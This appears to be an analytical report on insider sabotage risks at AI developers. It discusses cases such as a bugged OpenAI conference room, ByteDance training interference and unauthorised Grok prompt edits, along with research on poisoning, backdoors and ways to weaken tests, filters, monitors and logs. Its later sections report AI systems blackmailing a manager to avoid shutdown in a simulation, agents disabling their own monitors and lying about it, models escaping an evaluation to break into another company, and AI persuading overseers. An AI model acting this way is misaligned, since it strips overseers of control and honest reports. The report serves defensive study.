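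No case of someone posing as a cleaner at an AI company appears to have become public. The nearest well-known crime in another industry is the attempt in 2004 to steal about £229 million from the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank. According to the criminal case, which ended in 2009, a security supervisor at the bank named Kevin O'Donoghue let two hackers into the office out of hours, though people sometimes retell the story with thieves disguised as cleaners. The hackers installed software that recorded what employees typed, including their passwords, and the gang used the passwords to attempt transfers to accounts abroad. The transfers failed because the thieves made mistakes in the payment instructions.

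The two hackers did not need a convincing disguise, because an insider controlled who came in. Better badges or stricter visitor rules would have made little difference if O'Donoghue was the one enforcing them. Requiring a second guard to approve night visits would have helped more, as would cameras that the supervisor could not interfere with. The gang wanted money, but the same software on an AI engineer's computer could have captured the password to a training system. Anyone who logged in with it would have appeared in the records as the engineer. The password alone would not have been enough if the system also required a physical key that the engineer took home.

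### A recorder behind the television

The clearest recent case of physical intrusion at an AI company involves one of the company's own engineers. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty. The alleged offence amounts to eavesdropping, and nobody has accused him of sabotage.

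OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted what it recorded. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. People meeting in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

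*涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, says a physical security check of the room turned up the device. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, in which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relays the Financial Times's reporting, calls the check routine. Physical checks are a cheap, old-fashioned control, and this one found a device that a review of computer accounts would probably have missed.

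Alfozan had a legitimate reason to be in OpenAI's offices, but the Justice Department says he had no authority to enter that room or take part in the meetings there. Either the door was not secured against him or he found a way past it. Camera footage that showed him near the room on several dates before the discovery helped OpenAI identify him as a suspect. On 5 October he went into the room and looked behind the television, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar device beside his identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

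Prosecutors say he was due to fly to Riyadh three days later on a one-way ticket. In a court memorandum described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they also said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. OpenAI executives met government officials in the same room around the time the device was there. His phone contained photos of at least one other hidden recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms, and prosecutors think he may have planned to place more devices.

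Later filings suggest that the recording went on for much longer than two days. Antena 3 reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop and say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. A device installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have captured at most 72 hours. If both sets of figures are right, at least half of the audio must come from an earlier date or another device. The check that found this recorder would then have come too late for most of the meetings, or other rooms may have gone unchecked.

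Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox and used AI to transcribe them. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse purpose, and he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

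The evidence that a foreign government was involved is weaker than the early publicity implied. A grand jury indicted the engineer on 27 October on a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In November, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, they said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, though this does not prove that he stole it for someone else. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point and ordered his release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew.

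Prosecutors asked the next day to have his release revoked, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December that they would put the request to a judge that afternoon. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence has said it will seek a delay.

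An engineer's ordinary account would have been more useful than the conference room to someone who wanted to damage a model. But a saboteur might still want to hear conversations that the account could not reach, for example to learn which faults the company's testers had found and which they had missed. The alleged method would also work beside a more important machine, since a person who can spend a minute unobserved behind a television could do the same behind a workstation. A company that inspects only its executive meeting rooms would not find what they left there.

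### A badge without its owner

Employees can also falsify building records. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer with access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres, was secretly working with two companies in China. According to the 2024 indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the building where he worked, so that he appeared to be there when he was in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

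The badge reader correctly detected a valid card but could not identify who was holding it. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that Google learned of the deception only after Ding had resigned in December 2023, when officials discovered that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. They then reviewed surveillance footage and saw the colleague with the badge. Until then, nobody had a reason to compare the available footage with the entry log.

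Ding's case involved theft, and the false scans hid his absence. A saboteur could similarly carry a colleague's badge while damaging equipment. The entry log would then show the colleague's name, and an investigator who trusted the log would first question the wrong person.

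## Damage to training and to deployed models by staff

Most of the people who could damage a model can already reach its data, code and stored copies through their own accounts, because their jobs require it. They don't need to steal a password or pose as someone else. Different teams handle the model as it is developed from raw text into a public product, and an edit that would alarm one team may look routine to the next. Companies divide the work differently, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

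| Stage | Staff with ordinary access | What they could spoil | Trace it leaves | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Data engineers | The choice of sources, the stored text | Changed files, a record of the account that wrote them | A data engineer who compares versions |
| Training run | Researchers and interns who share the computers | Other people's jobs, shared code, settings | Job logs, code history, wasted computing time | Colleagues whose runs fail |
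| Saved checkpoints | Engineers who run training or manage storage | The weights | A jump in the model's error, a changed checksum | The team that watches the run |
| Post-training data | Researchers, contractors, data suppliers | Example answers, ratings | The examples themselves, and who added them | A reviewer who reads them |
| Deployed product | Product engineers | The system prompt, the choice of model that users get | Edit history, odd answers | Users |

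Nobody in the last column is a security specialist. They notice when something they rely on breaks, so obvious damage tends to be found quickly, while subtle damage can persist.

### Poisoned text in pre-training

Outsiders can influence much of the text that developers use for pre-training, so a staff member has less of an advantage there than at later stages. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who, working alone, left malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and in 2025 users could exploit this to get past its safety limits. But an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering, gets selected for training, or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether such an indirect method could produce anything as elaborate as a secret loyalty.

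The best evidence on how much text an attacker needs to poison a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share, which would make bigger models harder to poison because they train on more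 text.

The experiment has important limits. Its backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code on cue might need more examples. Commercial models also go through long post-training, which could weaken a backdoor planted earlier. The largest model in the experiment was small compared with the models companies now sell.

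Banerjee and Aarne's filter example assumes a training set of 100 trillion tokens and an attacker who needs to get 250 poisoned documents, or roughly 287,000 tokens, past the filter. If the filter catches a fraction *r* of poisoned text, an attacker who needs *N* tokens to get through must supply *N* ÷ (1 − *r*). The attacker must therefore supply about 29 million tokens if the filter catches 99 per cent, and about 287 million, or 250,000 documents, if it catches 99.9 per cent.

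The example also assumes that the filter never rejects good text. A filter that wrongly discarded 1 per cent of the clean text would throw away a trillion tokens to stop those 287 million. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even fairly good filters would make the model less capable for this reason, so a developer can't simply keep tightening them.

The example extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because its hypothetical model, with 5 trillion parameters, is nearly 400 times as large as the biggest one that Souly and colleagues trained. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model of that size. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate comparison of 24 models, in which larger ones picked up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. That makes it less likely that size alone protects a model, but it doesn't establish how many documents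 an attacker would need.

The filter matters much less to an employee who has permission to write to the finished dataset, because text she adds there doesn't pass through it. If the number from the experiment held, she would need 250 documents rather than 250,000. But the storage system would record which account changed the files, while a stranger who posts text on a public website leaves the developer no such record.

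### The intern at ByteDance

Damage to a training run is usually cruder. Researchers share large computer clusters, and someone who can start jobs or edit shared code can often stop or spoil a colleague's work. This sabotage can pass for an ordinary breakdown, because an engineer whose job has just crashed has good reason to suspect the hardware before suspecting a colleague. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to faulty hardware.

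In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had been an intern there for three years. *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, quotes an internal notice from that November in which ByteDance set out its allegations. According to the notice, Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training of models in one of the team's research projects, which wasted computing resources.

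The case became public through rumour. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* reports that messages in several WeChat groups on 18 October claimed the malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars. People who called themselves Tian's former colleagues wrote on GitHub that he had attacked the shared computers for two months. Nobody has verified who they were, though the two-month period matches ByteDance's own dates.

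ByteDance confirmed the dismissal the next day but denied the larger claims. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company called the figures for chips and money "seriously exaggerated". It also said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. Some of the posts had alleged that the intern sat in meetings about the failures and pretended to know nothing. If that is true, he could have heard what investigators suspected and which explanations they had ruled out.

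TechNode reported that Tian repeatedly denied involvement at the time. ByteDance sued him in Beijing, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* notes that Chinese companies often sue employees but seldom sue an intern for so much.

Legal experts told the Chinese press that the $1.1 million ByteDance claimed was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. If a training chip costs $2 an hour to rent, two months on 8,000 chips would cost about $23 million, and $1.1 million would pay for less than three days. By this rough estimate, the claim fits a much smaller incident than the one rumoured in the WeChat messages. However, a company can only recover losses it can prove, and ByteDance may have left out the time its researchers spent looking for faults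 that did not exist.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's review of the ruling. The payment is about 6 per cent of what ByteDance had asked for. It is unclear how the court valued the losses or whether it accepted the company's description of the tampering, since a finding of breach of contract doesn't by itself settle either point.

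Tian now admits only to shutting down another intern's program, which he told Bloomberg he did to free computing power for other researchers. He called this wrong but described it as a kind of vigilante justice, in which he retaliated in kind against the other intern. Stopping a program is quite different from altering code. Researchers can see that a program has stopped, and the computer's records normally show which user account stopped it. Altered code can keep running and produce bad results, which researchers may blame on their own ideas. ByteDance has not published the technical evidence that would show which account of Tian's actions is closer to the truth.

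Tian's skill makes the case more worrying. A company that graded access by job title would have treated him as a minor risk because he was an intern, although he was one of its most capable researchers. ByteDance said that he worked on commercial technology and not in its AI laboratory. Yet that December, while the suit was pending, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that his own department at ByteDance had published the work with Peking University.

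The case is also relevant to whether legal consequences deter insiders. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new company, about 400 times what the court ordered him to pay. Some of its ten staff came from ByteDance. Few saboteurs have written a prize-winning paper, as Tian did, but the people best able to damage a model may also be the ones other employers most want to hire.

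### Damaged weights and replaced weights

Even if ByteDance's version is right, the damage was lost research time, and no altered model reached the public. An employee with access to saved checkpoints could damage the model itself. Crude damage usually shows as a jump in the loss, a measure of the model's error that normally falls fairly smoothly during training. Engineers watching the loss can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but they lose the work done since then and may still have to find out whether a person or a fault caused the jump.

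Replacing the whole model with a separately trained version avoids that warning, because the substitute was properly trained, so its loss can look normal and it can do well on ability tests. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data as the main route of attack, but such swaps also concern them. A swap would still leave other traces. The substitute has to be trained either on the company's own machines, which log jobs, or elsewhere, in which case the file has to come in from outside. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes, which is a lot of data to move without explanation.

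A developer that suspects a swap during training would ideally repeat the run and compare results, but this rarely works. Training the same model twice on the same data does not normally produce identical weights, so auditors who get a different result cannot tell whether someone interfered. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into making training runs exactly reproducible. They also consider saving the weights at every step, but expect storage to be an obstacle. Saving 10 terabytes at each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes.

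A developer is more likely to catch a swapped model by checking that the file is the one it approved, for instance through signed checkpoints, than by inspecting the weights. Reese and colleagues tested methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. These methods were fast, and worked best on small models when investigators had trusted models for comparison. On large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

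### Why insiders matter more in post-training

An employee could change a model's behaviour without replacing the model, by tampering with the data used in post-training. This stage of training is meant to change behaviour, and its data include example answers for the model to imitate and ratings of which replies are better. Most of the data are private, although users contribute a little when they press a "thumbs up" button.

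Staff can work directly on private training data and may know what the filters will miss. Banerjee and Aarne think companies also vet this data less strictly than public text, but this is an informed guess, since developers publish little about how they check it. Outside suppliers add to the risk, because a developer may know nothing about the person who wrote a particular batch of answers.

The smaller volume of post-training data does help defenders. If 250 examples in a post-training set of 100,000 were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would see two or three on average, and would have only about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none. In Banerjee and Aarne's pre-training example, with 250,000 poisoned documents spread through 100 trillion tokens, a reviewer who read 1,000 documents would have about one chance in 350 of seeing a poisoned one. Reading samples by hand is therefore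 practical in the first case, provided that the reviewer recognises a poisoned example, but nearly useless in the second.

A reviewer can sometimes spot sabotage in the training data. In 2024 Anthropic researchers described models that they had trained to write sound code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The trigger and the bad behaviour both appeared in the training examples, so someone who read enough of them could have noticed the pattern. Standard safety training later did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained against examples of it, some models became better at recognising their trigger and hiding the behaviour at other times. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the backdoor themselves, but a company with a dishonest employee would not have that knowledge.

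Newer work weakens the case for relying on reviewers. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an experiment in which researchers used a language model to filter out poisoned examples. The model failed to remove them even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what the corrupted behaviour looked like. A second project, on "inductive backdoors", found that a model can learn both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from training data that contains neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of poisoning. These are laboratory results, and no company has reported that an employee used such a method against it.

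Developers increasingly use one model to write training data for another, so staff who choose the first model also affect what the second one learns. A corrupted model could pass on its faults this way. A record of which model produced each example would let investigators find the affected data.

Finding bad training examples after an attack is probably easier than screening for every possible attack beforehand. If users report that a model inserts a certain flaw into its code, investigators can search the training data for the examples that taught it to do so. Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of search as an open problem, but a more manageable one, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to look for. To identify a culprit, the company would also need to know who added each example and whose account they used.

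### Two changes to Grok's instructions

After release, a staff member can change a model's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt, and can undo the change with another edit. The weights stay the same, so checks on weights or training data would not detect the change. Two unauthorised edits of this kind became public in 2025, both involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

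In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Users were able to discover the edit because xAI let them see Grok's prompts, which Babuschkin said was deliberate.

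The second edit had more obvious effects. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to xAI, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy.

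xAI had a review process for prompt changes and said that whoever made the edit had circumvented it, but did not explain how. An employee might have had permission to skip the review, obtained approval for a change that nobody read properly, or edited the live system by another route. Each of these would require a different fix. In February, Babuschkin had described an employee who failed to ask for confirmation. xAI had a formal process by May at the latest, but the edit still reached the public.

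Neither case is clearly sabotage. According to xAI, the first employee wanted to improve the product. The motive for the second change is unknown because xAI did not name the person or give a reason. Musk had made similar claims about violence against white South Africans, and some commentators doubted that a lone employee was responsible. But nobody has produced evidence of who ordered or made the edit. The effect of the May change resembled the mildest form of model subversion, a political slant. It was easy to detect because Grok brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice.

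xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It published prompts almost immediately and continued to post revisions, so it kept the first promise at least in part.

That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the days before, a new line in its published prompt had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the line, but later traced the main cause to an update in the software around the model. The update had brought outdated instructions back into use, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Anyone checking a published prompt therefore needs to know whether the live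 system adds other instructions to it.

xAI said that the faulty update was active for 16 hours. A round-the-clock team should have been able to act sooner, given how offensive and how public the posts were, so the July incident counts against the monitoring promise, or at least against the team's power to intervene. It says little about the promise to prevent edits without review, because xAI described the update as its own mistake and did not blame a rogue employee. Outsiders can read the prompts that xAI chooses to publish, but they would need its internal change records to see who approved them.

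## Damage to oversight by the people who run it

An investigator who wants to find out who changed a model needs records that company staff keep. Other staff run the tests, filters, monitors and approvals that should catch a damaged model. Anyone who damages one of these safeguards hides whatever it would have caught, including faults that nobody planted.

In a hypothetical example, a safety test catches 90 per cent of dangerous faults and a live monitor catches 90 per cent of the rest, so one fault in a hundred gets past both. If someone secretly disables the monitor, one in ten gets through, and if the same person also controls the test, all of them may. In practice, the monitor may also miss the kinds of fault that escape the test. Secrecy adds to the danger, because a developer that knows its monitor has failed can delay a release, while one that doesn't know may give the model more access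 because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

### Tests, filters and monitors

A safety test gives a model a set of tasks and counts how often the model does something forbidden. The people who write the tasks, run them or report the results can make a model look safer than it is, and so can anyone who passes the tasks to the team that trains it. The main sign of such tampering is a result that another team can't repeat. If a model gives a forbidden answer 5 per cent of the time, a second team making 1,000 attempts would usually get a figure between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, so chance could not explain an earlier report of 1 per cent. Repetition is less useful for rare behaviour, because a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 attempts will probably pass both times.

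The second team should also write some tasks of its own, since repeating the originals would not expose someone who had chosen easy ones. Banerjee and Aarne think tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to reveal even a simple backdoor, so they want developers to examine the weights as well at every checkpoint. If a result changes abruptly between two checkpoints, investigators know roughly when the tampering took place.

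Engineers who maintain a data filter can weaken it by replacing it with a less accurate one, or by tampering with its development so that it never becomes accurate. Either may show up as an unexplained fall in the share of text that the filter rejects. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known-bad samples that a working filter should catch. With 100 planted samples, a filter that catches 99 per cent will miss about one, while a weakened filter that catches 90 per cent will miss about ten. Someone outside the filter team should choose the samples. The test can reveal only the kinds of weakness that the samples represent.

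Banerjee and Aarne also suggest giving different stages of filtering to different teams, so that no single insider understands the whole process. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who do understand it.

A live monitor watches a model at work and raises an alert when the model seems to misbehave. Anyone who installs the monitor, sets its sensitivity or decides which alerts matter could weaken it. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It expects a team to pause the activity if it can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule depends on the honesty of whoever makes that judgement. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers,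 which an insider could use as an argument for less monitoring.

If alerts fall while the workload stays the same, that is a reason to investigate, because someone may have damaged the monitoring. The model may also just be behaving better. Investigators can tell which by staging misbehaviour and checking whether the monitor flags it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers to report what fraction of known bad behaviour their monitors flag and how often the monitors raise false alarms. It notes that Anthropic trains deliberately misaligned models to see whether its monitoring detects them. A separate team could also compare the list of running programs with the list of those that send data to the monitor.

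### Logs and release approvals

Administrators can often edit or delete the logs of the systems they manage. Signs of this include a gap in the numbering of entries or a job that appears on the bill for computing time but not in the log. A copy held by another department or an outside company would reveal the edit, as long as the administrator can't access that copy. Some storage also allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones. Neither safeguard protects against an entry that was misleading from the start, such as the scans of Linwei Ding's badge at Google.

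The people who prepare the evidence for a release can leave something out, and the managers who approve it can sign without reading. An engineer with access to the live system might release a model that nobody approved. Warning signs include an approval dated before the tests finished and a live model whose checksum differs from the approved file's. Banerjee and Aarne want someone independent to compare the checksums. They also want a record of who approved the release, what testing took place and how the approvers expected the model to behave. If the model later behaves differently, investigators can use the record to tell whether the approvers knew about that behavior.

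### Executives and engineers

These checks depend on someone having the authority to carry them out, and a senior executive may be able to take that authority away. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think executives deserve particular scrutiny. A chief executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence reviews that might expose misconduct. Executives also decide the budgets and promotions of the people who do the checking.

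Banerjee and Aarne think the danger would be greatest if one company's models suddenly became far more capable. An executive might then instil a secret loyalty in a model and use it to sway government policy or public opinion. They cite no executive who has tried this.

Executives also have disadvantages as saboteurs. Colleagues, directors and journalists watch them. Few executives still write training code, so most would need help from an engineer, who would be a witness. Junior researchers don't need that help and attract less notice.

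An engineer is better placed to alter a filter or a log, while an executive is better placed to shorten a test or force through an approval. Executives are also harder to investigate. An engineer's managers can investigate her conduct and usually have a reason to. An executive's subordinates may lack both the power and a reason to investigate, so a serious check has to come from the board, a regulator or an outside evaluator with its own copy of the evidence.

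In a February 2026 risk report quoted in *Risk Reporting*, Anthropic said that its security standard at the time, ASL-3, did not cover sophisticated insiders. It wrote that defending against them required investment "beyond what we've currently achieved".

### How Volkswagen defeated a test

Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron as examples of what can happen when people have concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the most useful comparison because its fraud consisted of defeating a test. Its engineers could not make a new diesel engine meet American limits on nitrogen oxides at an acceptable cost. From 2006 they developed software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the controls did much less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put such software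 in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Official laboratory tests failed to detect the fraud for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for repairs, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. It later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over its 2.0-litre diesels. It also pleaded guilty to crimes that included obstruction of justice, because employees had deleted documents during the investigation.

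The fraud needed both executives and engineers, so the case doesn't settle which group is more dangerous. Engineers wrote the software, and supervisors approved it and helped to conceal it. American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who has denied wrongdoing.

An AI developer can borrow the method that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating and test its product in conditions the product's makers did not arrange. But the analogy fails in several ways. Volkswagen deceived a regulator for its own benefit, whereas an insider who sabotages a safety test deceives an employer that may well want the truth. Researchers could obtain the cars, but outsiders cannot obtain a model that a company uses only internally. The law also sets a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, and there is no comparable unit for a model's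 honesty.

A gap between a language model's behaviour in tests and in use does not show that a person cheated, because the model may recognise a test without anyone having trained it to. This is the most important difference from the Volkswagen case, in which engineers had written instructions for the cars to recognise the test, and investigators could find those instructions in the software.

### Recruiting, pressing or persuading an honest overseer

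A saboteur may not need to touch a test or a monitor if they can influence the person in charge of it. Foreign intelligence services have long recruited people in such positions. In the late 1980s the FBI asked Robert Hanssen to study possible moles in its ranks while he was secretly working for Moscow. Hanssen's offence was spying, but a state could similarly protect a saboteur by recruiting the person who reviews an AI company's security alerts. No such recruit at an AI company appears to have become public.

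Pressure from an employer is harder to judge, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

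OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute, and neither account describes sabotage. The researchers also warned that the news had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, OpenAI's oversight could suffer even if the company had good grounds to dismiss them.

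An AI system could also do the persuading. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five invented scenarios. In one, a chief executive relies on an internal AI whose forecasts have usually been right. Over a year it emphasises the costs of safety work, and then, on weak evidence, it tells her that a rival is almost certainly eight weeks from a breakthrough. She cuts testing short and later learns that the rival was months behind. In another, a security analyst suppresses important alerts. An auditor of such a case would find an authorised person making a decision within their job, so the logs and approvals could look normal.

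Levy and colleagues break the risk down into how often such decisions arise, how likely each is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. The eight researchers they surveyed estimated, on average, that access to a scheming AI rather than an honest one would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. They disagreed sharply about which scenarios were most dangerous. Some low estimates were based on the assumption that monitors would catch the AI, and some high ones on the assumption that it had already got past them. The figures are informed guesses from a very small group, and nobody has yet measured the effect on staff at an AI company.

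Evidence from real people is limited. Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer of myNetwork to accept its malicious code. Levy and colleagues report that AISI has since built a simulated test for this behaviour and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was similarly inclined to deceive. An AI might also threaten people. In a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, models learned that the manager about to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time in a text-only version, according to The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown*. That model is old and the company was fictional, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current model would threaten a real manager.

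One practical defence is to give overseers the underlying evidence as well as an AI's summary. In preliminary experiments by Levy and colleagues, AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions when they could read the source documents, but not when they couldn't. The experiments did not include human judges, but a research director who sees only an AI's account of why a project failed has little chance of noticing what it left out.

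### Staff access to models without public safeguards

Some overseers need tools that would be dangerous if misused. Testers often measure a model's capabilities using a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make the public version refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one in a trial of whether its model helped people plan virology work.

Internal models may also be more capable than anything on sale. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes scenarios in which a malicious insider removes a model's safety filters and has it launch a huge cyberattack, or gets it to hand its own weights to a foreign government. Such an insider could also ask the model to help damage oversight, and so would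 not need to be an expert in every system they wanted to alter.

The attack that METR investigated gives some idea of what such models can do, although no malicious insider was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that the main cause was an internal-only research model and that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

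*Risk Reporting* recommends that developers count the employees and contractors who can use model versions with reduced safeguards. It also covers whether developers log every interaction with internal models, and whether the standard versions refuse clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. Since testers make harmful requests as part of their job, a reviewer would need to compare the logs with a test plan approved by someone other than the testers.

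### Sabotage, neglect and authorised cuts

Oversight can weaken without any sabotage, as when a company decides to spend less on safety. CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* reports that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied long-term risks, in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. The people who made these decisions had the authority to do so and did not secretly tamper with anyone's work, though critics may think the decisions were reckless. The same applies to the executives who, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, put release dates ahead of requests for closer monitoring.

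People who run oversight can weaken it through neglect, without deciding to. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says he never knowingly met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Skilled staff can also do harm by mistake. *Risk Reporting* notes at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of bad intentions. Such training may teach a model to keep those signs out of its reasoning. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the mistake had affected the final version of Mythos Preview. An insider could cause the same damage on purpose, so investigators would need evidence of intent to distinguish sabotage from a mistake.

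Concealment is often the best available evidence that someone meant to damage oversight. A manager who tells the board that she has halved the testing has made a decision the board can reverse, but if she signs a statement that the full tests took place, she has falsified a safety record. People also hide honest mistakes to protect their careers, however, so concealment does not prove intent.

### Why no case is public

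No case of a person deliberately sabotaging an AI system's oversight appears to have become public. The nearest incidents involve AI agents. On 3 October 2026, one of OpenAI's agents switched off alerts meant for the company's security team while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor during a coding job and told the programmer it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring.

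There are reasons to think human cases are rare. Few people have the necessary access, there is little money in sabotage, and discovery could end a career. Someone who only wants less oversight can argue for it openly, and a manager may agree.

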